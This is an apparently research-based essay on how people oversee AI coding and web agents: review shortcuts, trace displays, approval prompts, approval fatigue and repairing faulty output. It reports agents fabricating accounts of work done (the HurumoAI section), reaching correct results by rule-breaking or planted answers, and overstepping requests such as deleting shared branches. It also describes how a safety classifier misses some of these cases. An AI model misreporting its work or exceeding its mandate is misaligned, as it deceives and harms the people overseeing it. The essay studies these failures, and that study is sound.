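Here S is the cost of writing the instructions, G the cost of producing the code, V the cost of checking it and R the cost of redoing it. I is a cost of invalidation, presumably for work that a later change makes useless. Instructions can range from a single sentence to formal rules that a computer can check, with examples and non-goals in between. More detail raises S and should lower V and R, so a given task may have a level of detail that minimizes the total. The paper proposes experiments to test this and predicts that the answer will vary between tasks. Even if researchers find such a level on average, a developer has to write the instructions before knowing what the agent would have got wrong without the extra detail.

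### When explaining is part of the job

The sum counts writing instructions only as extra work, but people sometimes benefit from having to explain themselves. Larsen-Ledet (2026), in *Generative AI at Work*, distinguishes mundane from productive articulation. Mundane articulation only makes the output fit the person and the situation. For example, a researcher who wants help structuring an article may have to specify that it is an academic article and not a news story. Productive articulation also develops the person's own understanding of the task, as when someone explains a problem to a colleague and thinks of the solution before the colleague replies.

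By this standard, telling an agent to use Python is mundane, and so is repeating the instruction a week later, but drafting a plan can be productive. One Reddit user whom Park and colleagues quote came away from planning with "a very clear understanding of how the features should work" and had solved many problems before any code existed. The planning might have helped the developer even if the agent had never run.

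Larsen-Ledet offers the distinction as a way of looking at AI systems and presents no new data. She also doubts that anyone can sort facts neatly into the two kinds. In one example, a quality inspector who also chairs the staff welfare committee asks for an email summarising complaints about test equipment. What the email should contain depends on which role the inspector is acting in and whether the email will go to management, the inspection team or everyone. Stating a job title, which can seem a mundane chore, might prompt the inspector to decide what the email is for.

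Work that continues over many sessions requires more explaining, because somebody has to restore the context each time. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (Çögenli, 2026) describes a manuscript, developed with Claude's help, that calls the effort of keeping such a collaboration usable "continuity labour". The manuscript draws on the record of a founder without technical training who designed a mobile app with an AI assistant over five sessions and 843 conversation turns.

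Larsen-Ledet argues that AI will be an asset at work only if it reduces the mundane work of supplying context and leaves people free for the productive kind. An instruction file reduces some of the mundane work, since a developer can write down a fact once instead of repeating it, but the file then has to be maintained. The distinction also makes the burden harder to measure, because a survey of the hours people spend supplying context will usually count both kinds together, and some of those hours would have gone into thinking about the task anyway.

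### During and after the run

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it did so briefly. The researchers suggest that this was because the tasks were split up. On production software, an agent typically ran for between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so waiting for the result was easier. Developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

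The developers in the 2026 study by Park and colleagues treated waiting as a stage of its own. While an agent ran, many alternated between watching it and doing something else. Some planned the next task or supervised another agent, and one said they might watch YouTube.

The 17 interviewees discussed review after the run more than any other form of oversight. They reviewed more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on his knowing exactly what the code did. Another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype she needed only for a demonstration.

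The developers named two difficulties. The first was that they were unfamiliar with code they had not written. One compared it to handwriting, since people read their own much faster than anyone else's. Another wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" working out where and how to make it. The second difficulty was that they felt obliged to reread everything after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing might also change others.

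### Four shortcuts

The developers had so much to read that they took shortcuts to read less. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four, each of which relies on an assumption about the agent.

Some developers reviewed the plan and took it as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One said he looked at the plan and the end result and did not care what the agent did in between. This works if the agent keeps to the plan, but the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed include complaints about agents that changed their own criteria or slipped in extra work.

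Others took code to be correct if it passed the tests. One developer thought that with good enough tests, people could stop reading the code, though they would have to review the tests and take full responsibility for them. Someone also has to make sure the tests run. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, the outdated command led Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check its fix with no tests on the first attempt in 19 of 40 runs.

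A third way developers saved time was to skim summaries, the agent's stated reasons or the names of the functions it had added. One developer asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Another checked whether the agent's work matched its account of what it was doing. That can reveal an inconsistency, but an agent that has misunderstood the task may describe the wrong job and then do exactly what it described.

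Finally, developers deferred to the agent in areas they did not know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of Go. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but two models may well make the same mistake.

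Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the shortcuts developers take when supervising agents are "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. Agents produce more than a person can fully examine, so people look for supervision that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. At first, one researcher saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as a way of coping. They resolved the disagreement by re-examining the developers' motives.

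The interviews give this argument some support. The same people checked important code closely and prototypes lightly, as one would expect if they were rationing effort rather than if they had stopped caring. One developer said that examining every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". But the study did not compare developers who had more time with those who had less, so it cannot show that the shortcuts were necessary, and a shortcut taken for a good reason can still be unsafe. Dhanorkar and colleagues leave open which of the four shortcuts are worth accepting. That depends on how many errors get past each one, which takes experiments to find out.

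## Checking output that looks right

An agent's output can look right and still be wrong, and checking it properly can take nearly as long as doing the task. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of asking an agent for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on a listings website. The agent replies with an address. Somebody can confirm in a minute that the apartment exists and what it costs, but has to search the listings again to confirm that nothing cheaper is available.

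To check an agent's answer thoroughly, a person has to work out the goal, the method and the path the agent took. The goal determines what counts as a right answer, such as whether an apartment in a neighbouring city would do. The method is how someone should search for it, here by setting the location, filtering for student housing and sorting by price. The path is what the agent did. In this case, it filtered and sorted correctly but searched Highland Park instead of Detroit, and a checker could not tell that from a bare address. Someone who does the task without an agent already knows the path they took.

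Zhang and colleagues watched 14 people check web agents' answers, half of which were wrong. With an ordinary display, people saw the answer, some links and a list of the agent's steps. They often switched between the list and their own browser, repeating the agent's searches one by one. In about a quarter of the trials that ended in a correct answer, they opened a browser straight away and did the task themselves.

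Most of an agent's steps are also irrelevant to checking its work. In 96 runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent took about 12 steps on average, and a checker needed to see only about three. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches and scrolling. But the checker doesn't know in advance which steps matter.

Some output is much easier to check than to produce. If an agent finds a discount code, its user can test the code in seconds. Checking is harder when the answer depends on everything the agent looked through, or when how the agent reached a number matters as much as the number itself.

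### A right number from a wrong method

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a case of the second kind from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory was testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept. One task used video of fruit flies near a small light that turned on and off. Tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare their speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory normally averages the speeds for each fly, then averages across the flies.

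The agent produced a tidy file with numbers inside the tolerance the team had set. The team learned only by reviewing the agent's method that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Some made-up speeds for four flies, in millimetres per second, show how this can happen.

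| Fly | Light off | Light on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| B | 6 | 16 | +10 |
| C | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| D | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Average of all four | 10 | 14.25 | +4.25 |

If the test accepts any number within 0.5 of the true average, an agent that looks only at fly A passes on all three. If it had picked fly C, it would have reported that the light slows flies down. Using only fly A also hides the fact that one of the four flies did slow down. And if the agent copies fly A's numbers for the others, a biologist studying how much the flies differ will wrongly find no difference.

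Passi and Singh distinguish a method from an agent's "working". A method is an agreed way of doing a task, often one that other people have validated, so that they can trust, repeat or dispute the result. The working is what the agent did on a particular occasion, including any shortcuts and substitutions.

A lucky shortcut may do no harm if somebody needs a number only once and can check it another way. The laboratory could check it because it was testing the agent on a task with a known answer. A scientist with a new recording has no known answer, so the method is her main reason to believe the number. If she runs the same code on recordings of next month's flies, she also needs it to work without luck.

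Other tests have found agents getting right results by unsound methods. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches the correct end state but breaks a rule it had to follow. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which summarises that work, agents violated procedure in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on one benchmark, for example by skipping a required policy check or making up a communication.

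Some violations are minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes agents that ignored an instruction to use a calculator and added up prices in their text instead. In the paper's example, $248 plus $259, the agent got the sum right, but it could get another sum wrong without anyone noticing.

Agents can also succeed by finding the answer rather than working it out. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) planted an answer where agents could find it, correct in some runs and wrong in others. In one version of the test, scores were 19 to 26 percentage points higher when the planted answer was correct. Some of those successes therefore came from the planted answer, and no one could tell which from the score alone.

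### A plausible plot

Another of the laboratory's tasks was to label a fly's leg movements as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. The agent calculates the leg tip's speed from its position in each frame and smooths out the noise. It can then label speeds below a cut-off as stance and the rest as swing. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, because flies also move their legs to groom themselves. The agent therefore has to line the speeds up with a second file that marks the walking periods.

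Ryo had a way to see whether such an analysis had gone badly wrong. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted the positions of the two front legs and looked for one line rising while the other fell. This takes seconds but requires knowing how flies walk.

A smaller error can get past this check. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs, the two lines still alternate, and the walking periods seem to be in the right place. Ryo described this as a general hazard, not as something that happened in a particular run.

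The damage depends on what the labels are for. If a leg switches between stance and swing every ten frames, a shift of one frame makes one label in ten wrong. That would hardly change an estimate of how long the leg spends on the ground, but it could spoil a study of exactly when the leg lifts. To catch the error, somebody would have to compare labels with individual frames of the video, which means doing some of the labelling by hand.

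Agents sometimes don't take even a quick look at their output. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent wrote code to track flies in video but never displayed the results as an image. The tracking contained errors that a person would probably have spotted by looking.

### Reading the record

The full trace would have revealed the stand-in fly, but traces can be very long. Passi and Singh give an example from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). A team of five agents worked on a trivia question that asked which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents had separate jobs, which were planning, writing code, running it, reading files and browsing the web. They exchanged 90 messages, and the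 log came to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading.

Their answer was wrong, as the correct one is Honolulu and Braintree, Massachusetts. A reader of the log would have to find where the agents made the mistake, and might also need to look up the presidents' birthplaces. The same team also got a question about a baseball player's 1977 season wrong, after 71 messages and 6,368 words. Epperson and colleagues chose these two questions because the team consistently failed them, so the logs may be longer than usual. Newer agents may need fewer messages for a trivia question, but people also give them much bigger jobs.

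One shortcut developers take is to read the agent's summary, but the summary comes from the system whose work is in doubt. Passi and Singh argue that an agent's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, because such accounts are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who had similar doubts and wanted a record of the agent's observable actions instead of its own description of them.

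### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can avoid some of this reading by running tests, but a test catches only the kind of error it was written to catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check an agent's code when it passes the tests but is still wrong.

They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the system had already done well several times. Some did this on purpose, while others realised only later that they had stopped checking. One of them realised it after discovering that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

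In the experiment that followed, 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each person received two correct programs, two with a silent defect and two that visibly failed. Every program had to pass automatic checks before the participant could hand it in, and the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Programs with a silent defect passed these checks, while a visible failure came with a comment that pointed to the problem.

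In one task, the program had to calculate what each club member owed, but it silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. In the first round of tasks, for example, their ratings averaged 4.30 when they had fixed it and 4.12 when they had not. Visible failures were hard to overlook, since nobody could hand in a program that failed the checks.

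Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three senses of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people believe they checked. The researchers measured it by asking participants to rate their confidence and thoroughness.
- Behavioural oversight is what people can be seen doing to check, such as reading the code, running extra tests, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent.
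- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

People often had the first two without the third. The table shows how far participants got with the 71 silent defects.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
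| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Nearly everyone checked something, but fewer checked something relevant, and this was the biggest drop. In 23 cases, participants did only generic checking, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, they had evidence of the defect but did not understand what it meant.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence. Participants rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. But the ratings were mainly useful for comparing one person's own tasks, because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than anyone else.

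Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, presumably in part because the fix itself took time. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect (62%, against 43% on the others), perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so an employer who judged reviewers by their keystrokes would miss much of this work.

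The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed, so practice at delegating does not seem to replace knowledge of the work.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checking, but their checks were better targeted. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice.

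People may stay alert only briefly after seeing the agent fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this needs a larger study.

The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed the refund defect in nine of 12 cases. In another task, an extra character made the program merge classes that ran back to back, and only one of 12 participants fixed it. The programs were also short, and one participant admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. At work, people might check more carefully, but they would often have far more code to review.

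### Whether better traces help

If people miss errors because traces are long and tedious, a clearer display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser and the user sees its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

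In the first study, people used the ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the people noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

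The second study compared three summaries that the researchers had made by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

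People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show that an agent opened the right page and compared the prices without showing that it misread one of them. But when participants used the specification, they found it hard to follow without an account of what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often.

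For the third study, the researchers therefore linked a specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and had about five minutes for each. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
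| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that the whole gain came from judging correct answers, and that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display helped them find errors faster, but it also made them more confident when they were mistaken.

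With so few participants, the true effects could be much larger or smaller. The growth in mistaken confidence is the clearest effect, but even that could be close to zero. A plausible reason for it is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent's own trace recorded as met, even when the trace was wrong.

Two other studies seem more encouraging, but they tested whether people could tell what had happened in an agent's run, such as where an error occurred. Participants did not have to decide whether to accept the agent's answer. Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, a display that draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. In their test, 20 people answered 95% of questions correctly with the diagram and 76% with an ordinary log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a rise from 80% to 93% with another display, in a test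 with eight people.

When Zhang and colleagues did ask people to judge answers, the results were closer to those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Zhang's team built HANSEL, a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters. It cut the average time to check an answer correctly from 168 to 130 seconds. Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while participants' confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

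A clearer display makes it easier to see what an agent did, but the reader still needs a standard to judge it by. For example, if a trace shows that an agent measured only one fly, the reader has to know that the laboratory averages measurements from all the flies to recognize the mistake.

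## Approving actions while an agent runs

An approval prompt lets a person refuse an action before the agent takes it, whereas someone who checks finished output can only find damage already done. Developers who do not watch an agent live may look at what it is doing during a run only when a prompt appears.

### One prompt from start to finish

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, could at first read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. The rule depended on the type of action, not how dangerous it was, so a harmless command triggered a prompt just as a harmful one did. The requests can add up quickly. In the sessions behind Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more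 than 100, though some of those would have been reads that needed no approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code. Developers keep some branches on their own computers and others on a shared server, where colleagues use them too. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

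Under the original rule, this command brings up a prompt. Most products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). For this command, the line might contain a pattern and an instruction to delete, but not the names of the branches. Shorter commands can be just as hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in setup.py.

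To make a sound decision, the user has to know what the command does, which branches match the pattern, whether anyone still needs them and whether anyone could restore them. Finding out might mean looking at the server and messaging a colleague. The user also has to remember the original request and decide whether it covered the server. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that each approval requires the user to think like an expert in the task, anticipate side effects and keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions, and that current interfaces do little to support this. Checking the branches properly could take several minutes, while clicking "accept" takes a second.

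Prompts also interrupt whatever else the person is doing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One felt that having to click "every 10 seconds" cancelled out the time the agent saved. Another, who did read the requests, found it exhausting. If the agent asks for approval while its user is at lunch, the work stops until they come back.

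### Approval fatigue

People who get many requests tend to pay less attention to each one, which researchers and developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code.

Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 107 practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

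People who are careful about an agent's code are not necessarily careful about its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited agents' actions, so an action that nobody examines beforehand may never be examined.

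Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues still found this association after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

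These are people's own accounts of their habits, but Anthropic can record what users click. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier figure. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

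Experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Meanwhile, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent went from 5% for newer users to about 9% for experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

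Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. A person who approves each action can object at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more relaxed from the start. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Most interruptions were not about safety, so they show that experienced users are still paying attention to the task, but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

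### Inattention or harmless requests

We can't tell from a 97% approval rate alone whether people have stopped looking at the requests or nearly all of them are fine. If ten of every 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests, and someone who never looks approves 100%.

Some evidence supports the harmless interpretation. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers appeared irreversible. Both interpretations can also be true of the same person, since a long run of harmless requests is a fairly good reason to stop reading them.

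Anthropic suggests that users approve actions by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people may reject a safe plan if they prefer a different approach, but they have less reason to care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

A better test is to plant a bad request and see who refuses it. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. They gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action. The published totals are as follows.

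| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

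This is the best evidence so far that people stop checking what they approve, but it comes from a company that was about to replace manual approval with the classifier. The testers may have been less careful than people are with their own projects, because they were working in a test environment where a deleted database would not have harmed them. Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned people to see the command early or late. If it didn't, those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with.

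How often people refuse safe requests also matters, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a test that covers both missed dangers and needless refusals, in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions on a mix of unsafe and legitimate requests.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own settings, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

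### The parallel with hospital alerts

Hospitals have measured a similar problem for decades. Prescribing software may warn a doctor about an allergy, the dose or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%.

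In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors then judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The override rate alone is a poor guide to this share. In two studies of dose warnings in intensive care, doctors overrode 93.0% and 96.8% of the warnings, but the judges considered 88.8% of the overrides appropriate in the first study and only 43.9% in the second.

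Researchers who study hospital alerts have seldom defined fatigue precisely. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found a working definition in only one of 22 systematic reviews. They recommend measuring fatigue as a large, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers comes close to this measure, though it covers only a single session. Ray and colleagues also suggest that fatigue is more likely to be present when people override all types of alert at similar rates. By that standard, developers' extra care with deletions suggests they still use some judgement.

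Medication alerts are an imperfect comparison for approval prompts. A medication alert appears because the software has detected a possible danger, so a doctor who overrides it is disregarding a warning. An approval prompt may appear only because the agent is about to run a command, so a user who accepts it may not be disregarding any warning. The doctor also chose the drug and knows why, whereas the user has to work out why the agent is trying to delete a branch. And experts can check a prescription against published guidelines, but whether the agent should delete the branch depends largely on what the user meant.

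### Asking less often

The simplest way to reduce prompts is to let people save their answers. A user can click "always allow" or write a rule for a type of command, but then has to make the rule narrow enough. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they had used "always allow" just to get rid of the prompt, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

Writing rules in advance may not protect users any better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated agent went beyond what its user had requested. According to the summary by Salerno and colleagues, the 113 participants' own rules blocked less of this overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. For their rules, participants mostly chose "ask", so they were still prompted to decide.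 They then approved most of the overreaching actions.

Some products ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. The person makes fewer, more meaningful decisions, but has to predict from the plan what the agent will do. The user in the earlier example would probably have approved a plan to "remove stale branches".

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach, so the agent can work inside it largely without asking for approval. Adding one to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic. With the network off by default, the agent could not have deleted branches on a server unless somebody had made an exception. But somebody has to set these limits, and Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

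Anthropic decided that it could not expect users of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, to judge shell commands. It put a stricter boundary around the agent's code and had users choose a folder for the agent to work in. The agent can still damage what is in that folder, so the user has to think about what to put there.

Anthropic's newest approach is the classifier from the experiment, which it calls auto mode. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. Approval prompts now depend more on an action's risk. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. For most other actions, a fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check reviews what was flagged. The classifier would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive. After a block, the agent looks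 for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Users therefore have to word their requests more carefully.

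Claude Code also switches from auto mode back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The person then gets approval prompts from a session that is already going badly, possibly after spending an hour on something else. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some users put the time they save into running more agents. Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He goes back to approving actions himself when the work affects other teams. Keeping up with several sessions is also tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

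## Repairing output and passing the repair to others

When an agent makes a mistake, a person can correct the output, start again, work around the mistake or pass it on to others. For example, an agent preparing a quarterly report for a sales analyst might count refunded orders as sales.

If the analyst notices the error, she can correct the report herself. She has to find the refunds, subtract them, and change every chart and sentence that relied on the old total. The agent's log shows a completed task, and the file's version history may show what she changed, but not the hour she spent working out why the total looked high.

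She can also add a line about refunds to her instructions and run the agent again. Typing the line takes a minute, but the new report may differ from the old one in other ways, so she has to check all of it. The abandoned run stays in the agent's log and on the company's computing bill, but nobody reading the final report can tell that it was the second attempt.

A workaround is quicker. She leaves the agent as it is, keeps her own spreadsheet of refunds, and subtracts them from the agent's total. This takes a few minutes each quarter for as long as the report exists, and it hides the fault, much as removing the robots' scrubbers did at the airport. The spreadsheet is the only record, so a successor who doesn't know about it will report the wrong total.

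If the analyst doesn't fix the agent's mistake, the report goes out with it, and a colleague in finance spends an afternoon finding out why the sales figures don't match the accounts. That afternoon is counted as time spent on the colleague's assigned work, and the analyst's record shows a report delivered on time.

The analyst may have passed the mistake on without being careless. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) notes that workers may not understand a finished-looking document well enough to verify or change it, particularly outside their own field. But Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, though the figure doesn't show how often they do so.

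Sometimes the mistake reaches a customer. Lockey and Gillespie cite Deloitte Australia, which apologised in October 2025 for a report it prepared for the federal government. The report cost A$440,000 and contained multiple AI-generated errors.

### A company staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff had nobody to pass mistakes on to, because he was the only human at HurumoAI, a company he started for his podcast *Shell Game*. Two AI agents were co-founders and three more were employees. They could send emails, post in the company's chat and make phone calls.

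In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff said that agents would phone him unexpectedly to describe work they claimed to have done that day but had not. He came to assume that about 10% of what they told him was made up, and he had to work out which 10%. If an agent reports ten finished tasks and one of them is fictitious, he may have to check all ten to find it.

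Ratliff found it easy to have an agent redo its work because he did not have to think about its feelings or career. But he said that all of his agents kept making things up, and that a company would normally ease out a human employee who did that, though he eventually got used to it.

Ratliff also hired a human intern, Julia, and had an agent called Megan supervise her. This went badly because the agents sometimes forgot what they had asked Julia to do, so they could not check whether she had done it. Ratliff therefore had to oversee Megan's management of Julia as well.

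The company did build a working product, Sloth Surf, with a fair number of users. It sends an agent to watch the videos a procrastinator was about to watch and emails back a summary. Ratliff was making a show about how odd such a company would feel, and he did not log his hours, so the 10% is an impression. His account is still useful because it covers work that can't be tested by running it, such as a phone call about a meeting that never happened. Most descriptions of repairing agents' work come from programmers, who can at least run the code to see if it works.

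### Workslop

In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab popularised the term "workslop" for faulty output that people send to colleagues. Their *Harvard Business Review* article defined it as AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward.

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers and found that 40% had received workslop in the previous month. Each incident took up an average of 1 hour 56 minutes of the recipient's time. About half of recipients considered the sender less creative, capable and reliable than before, 42% considered them less trustworthy, and 32% did not want to work with them again. 53% of employees admitted to sending workslop at least some of the time.

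BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. It calls this a minimum because the estimate leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. BetterUp also sells a remedy, and its summary of the research ends by advertising its platform.

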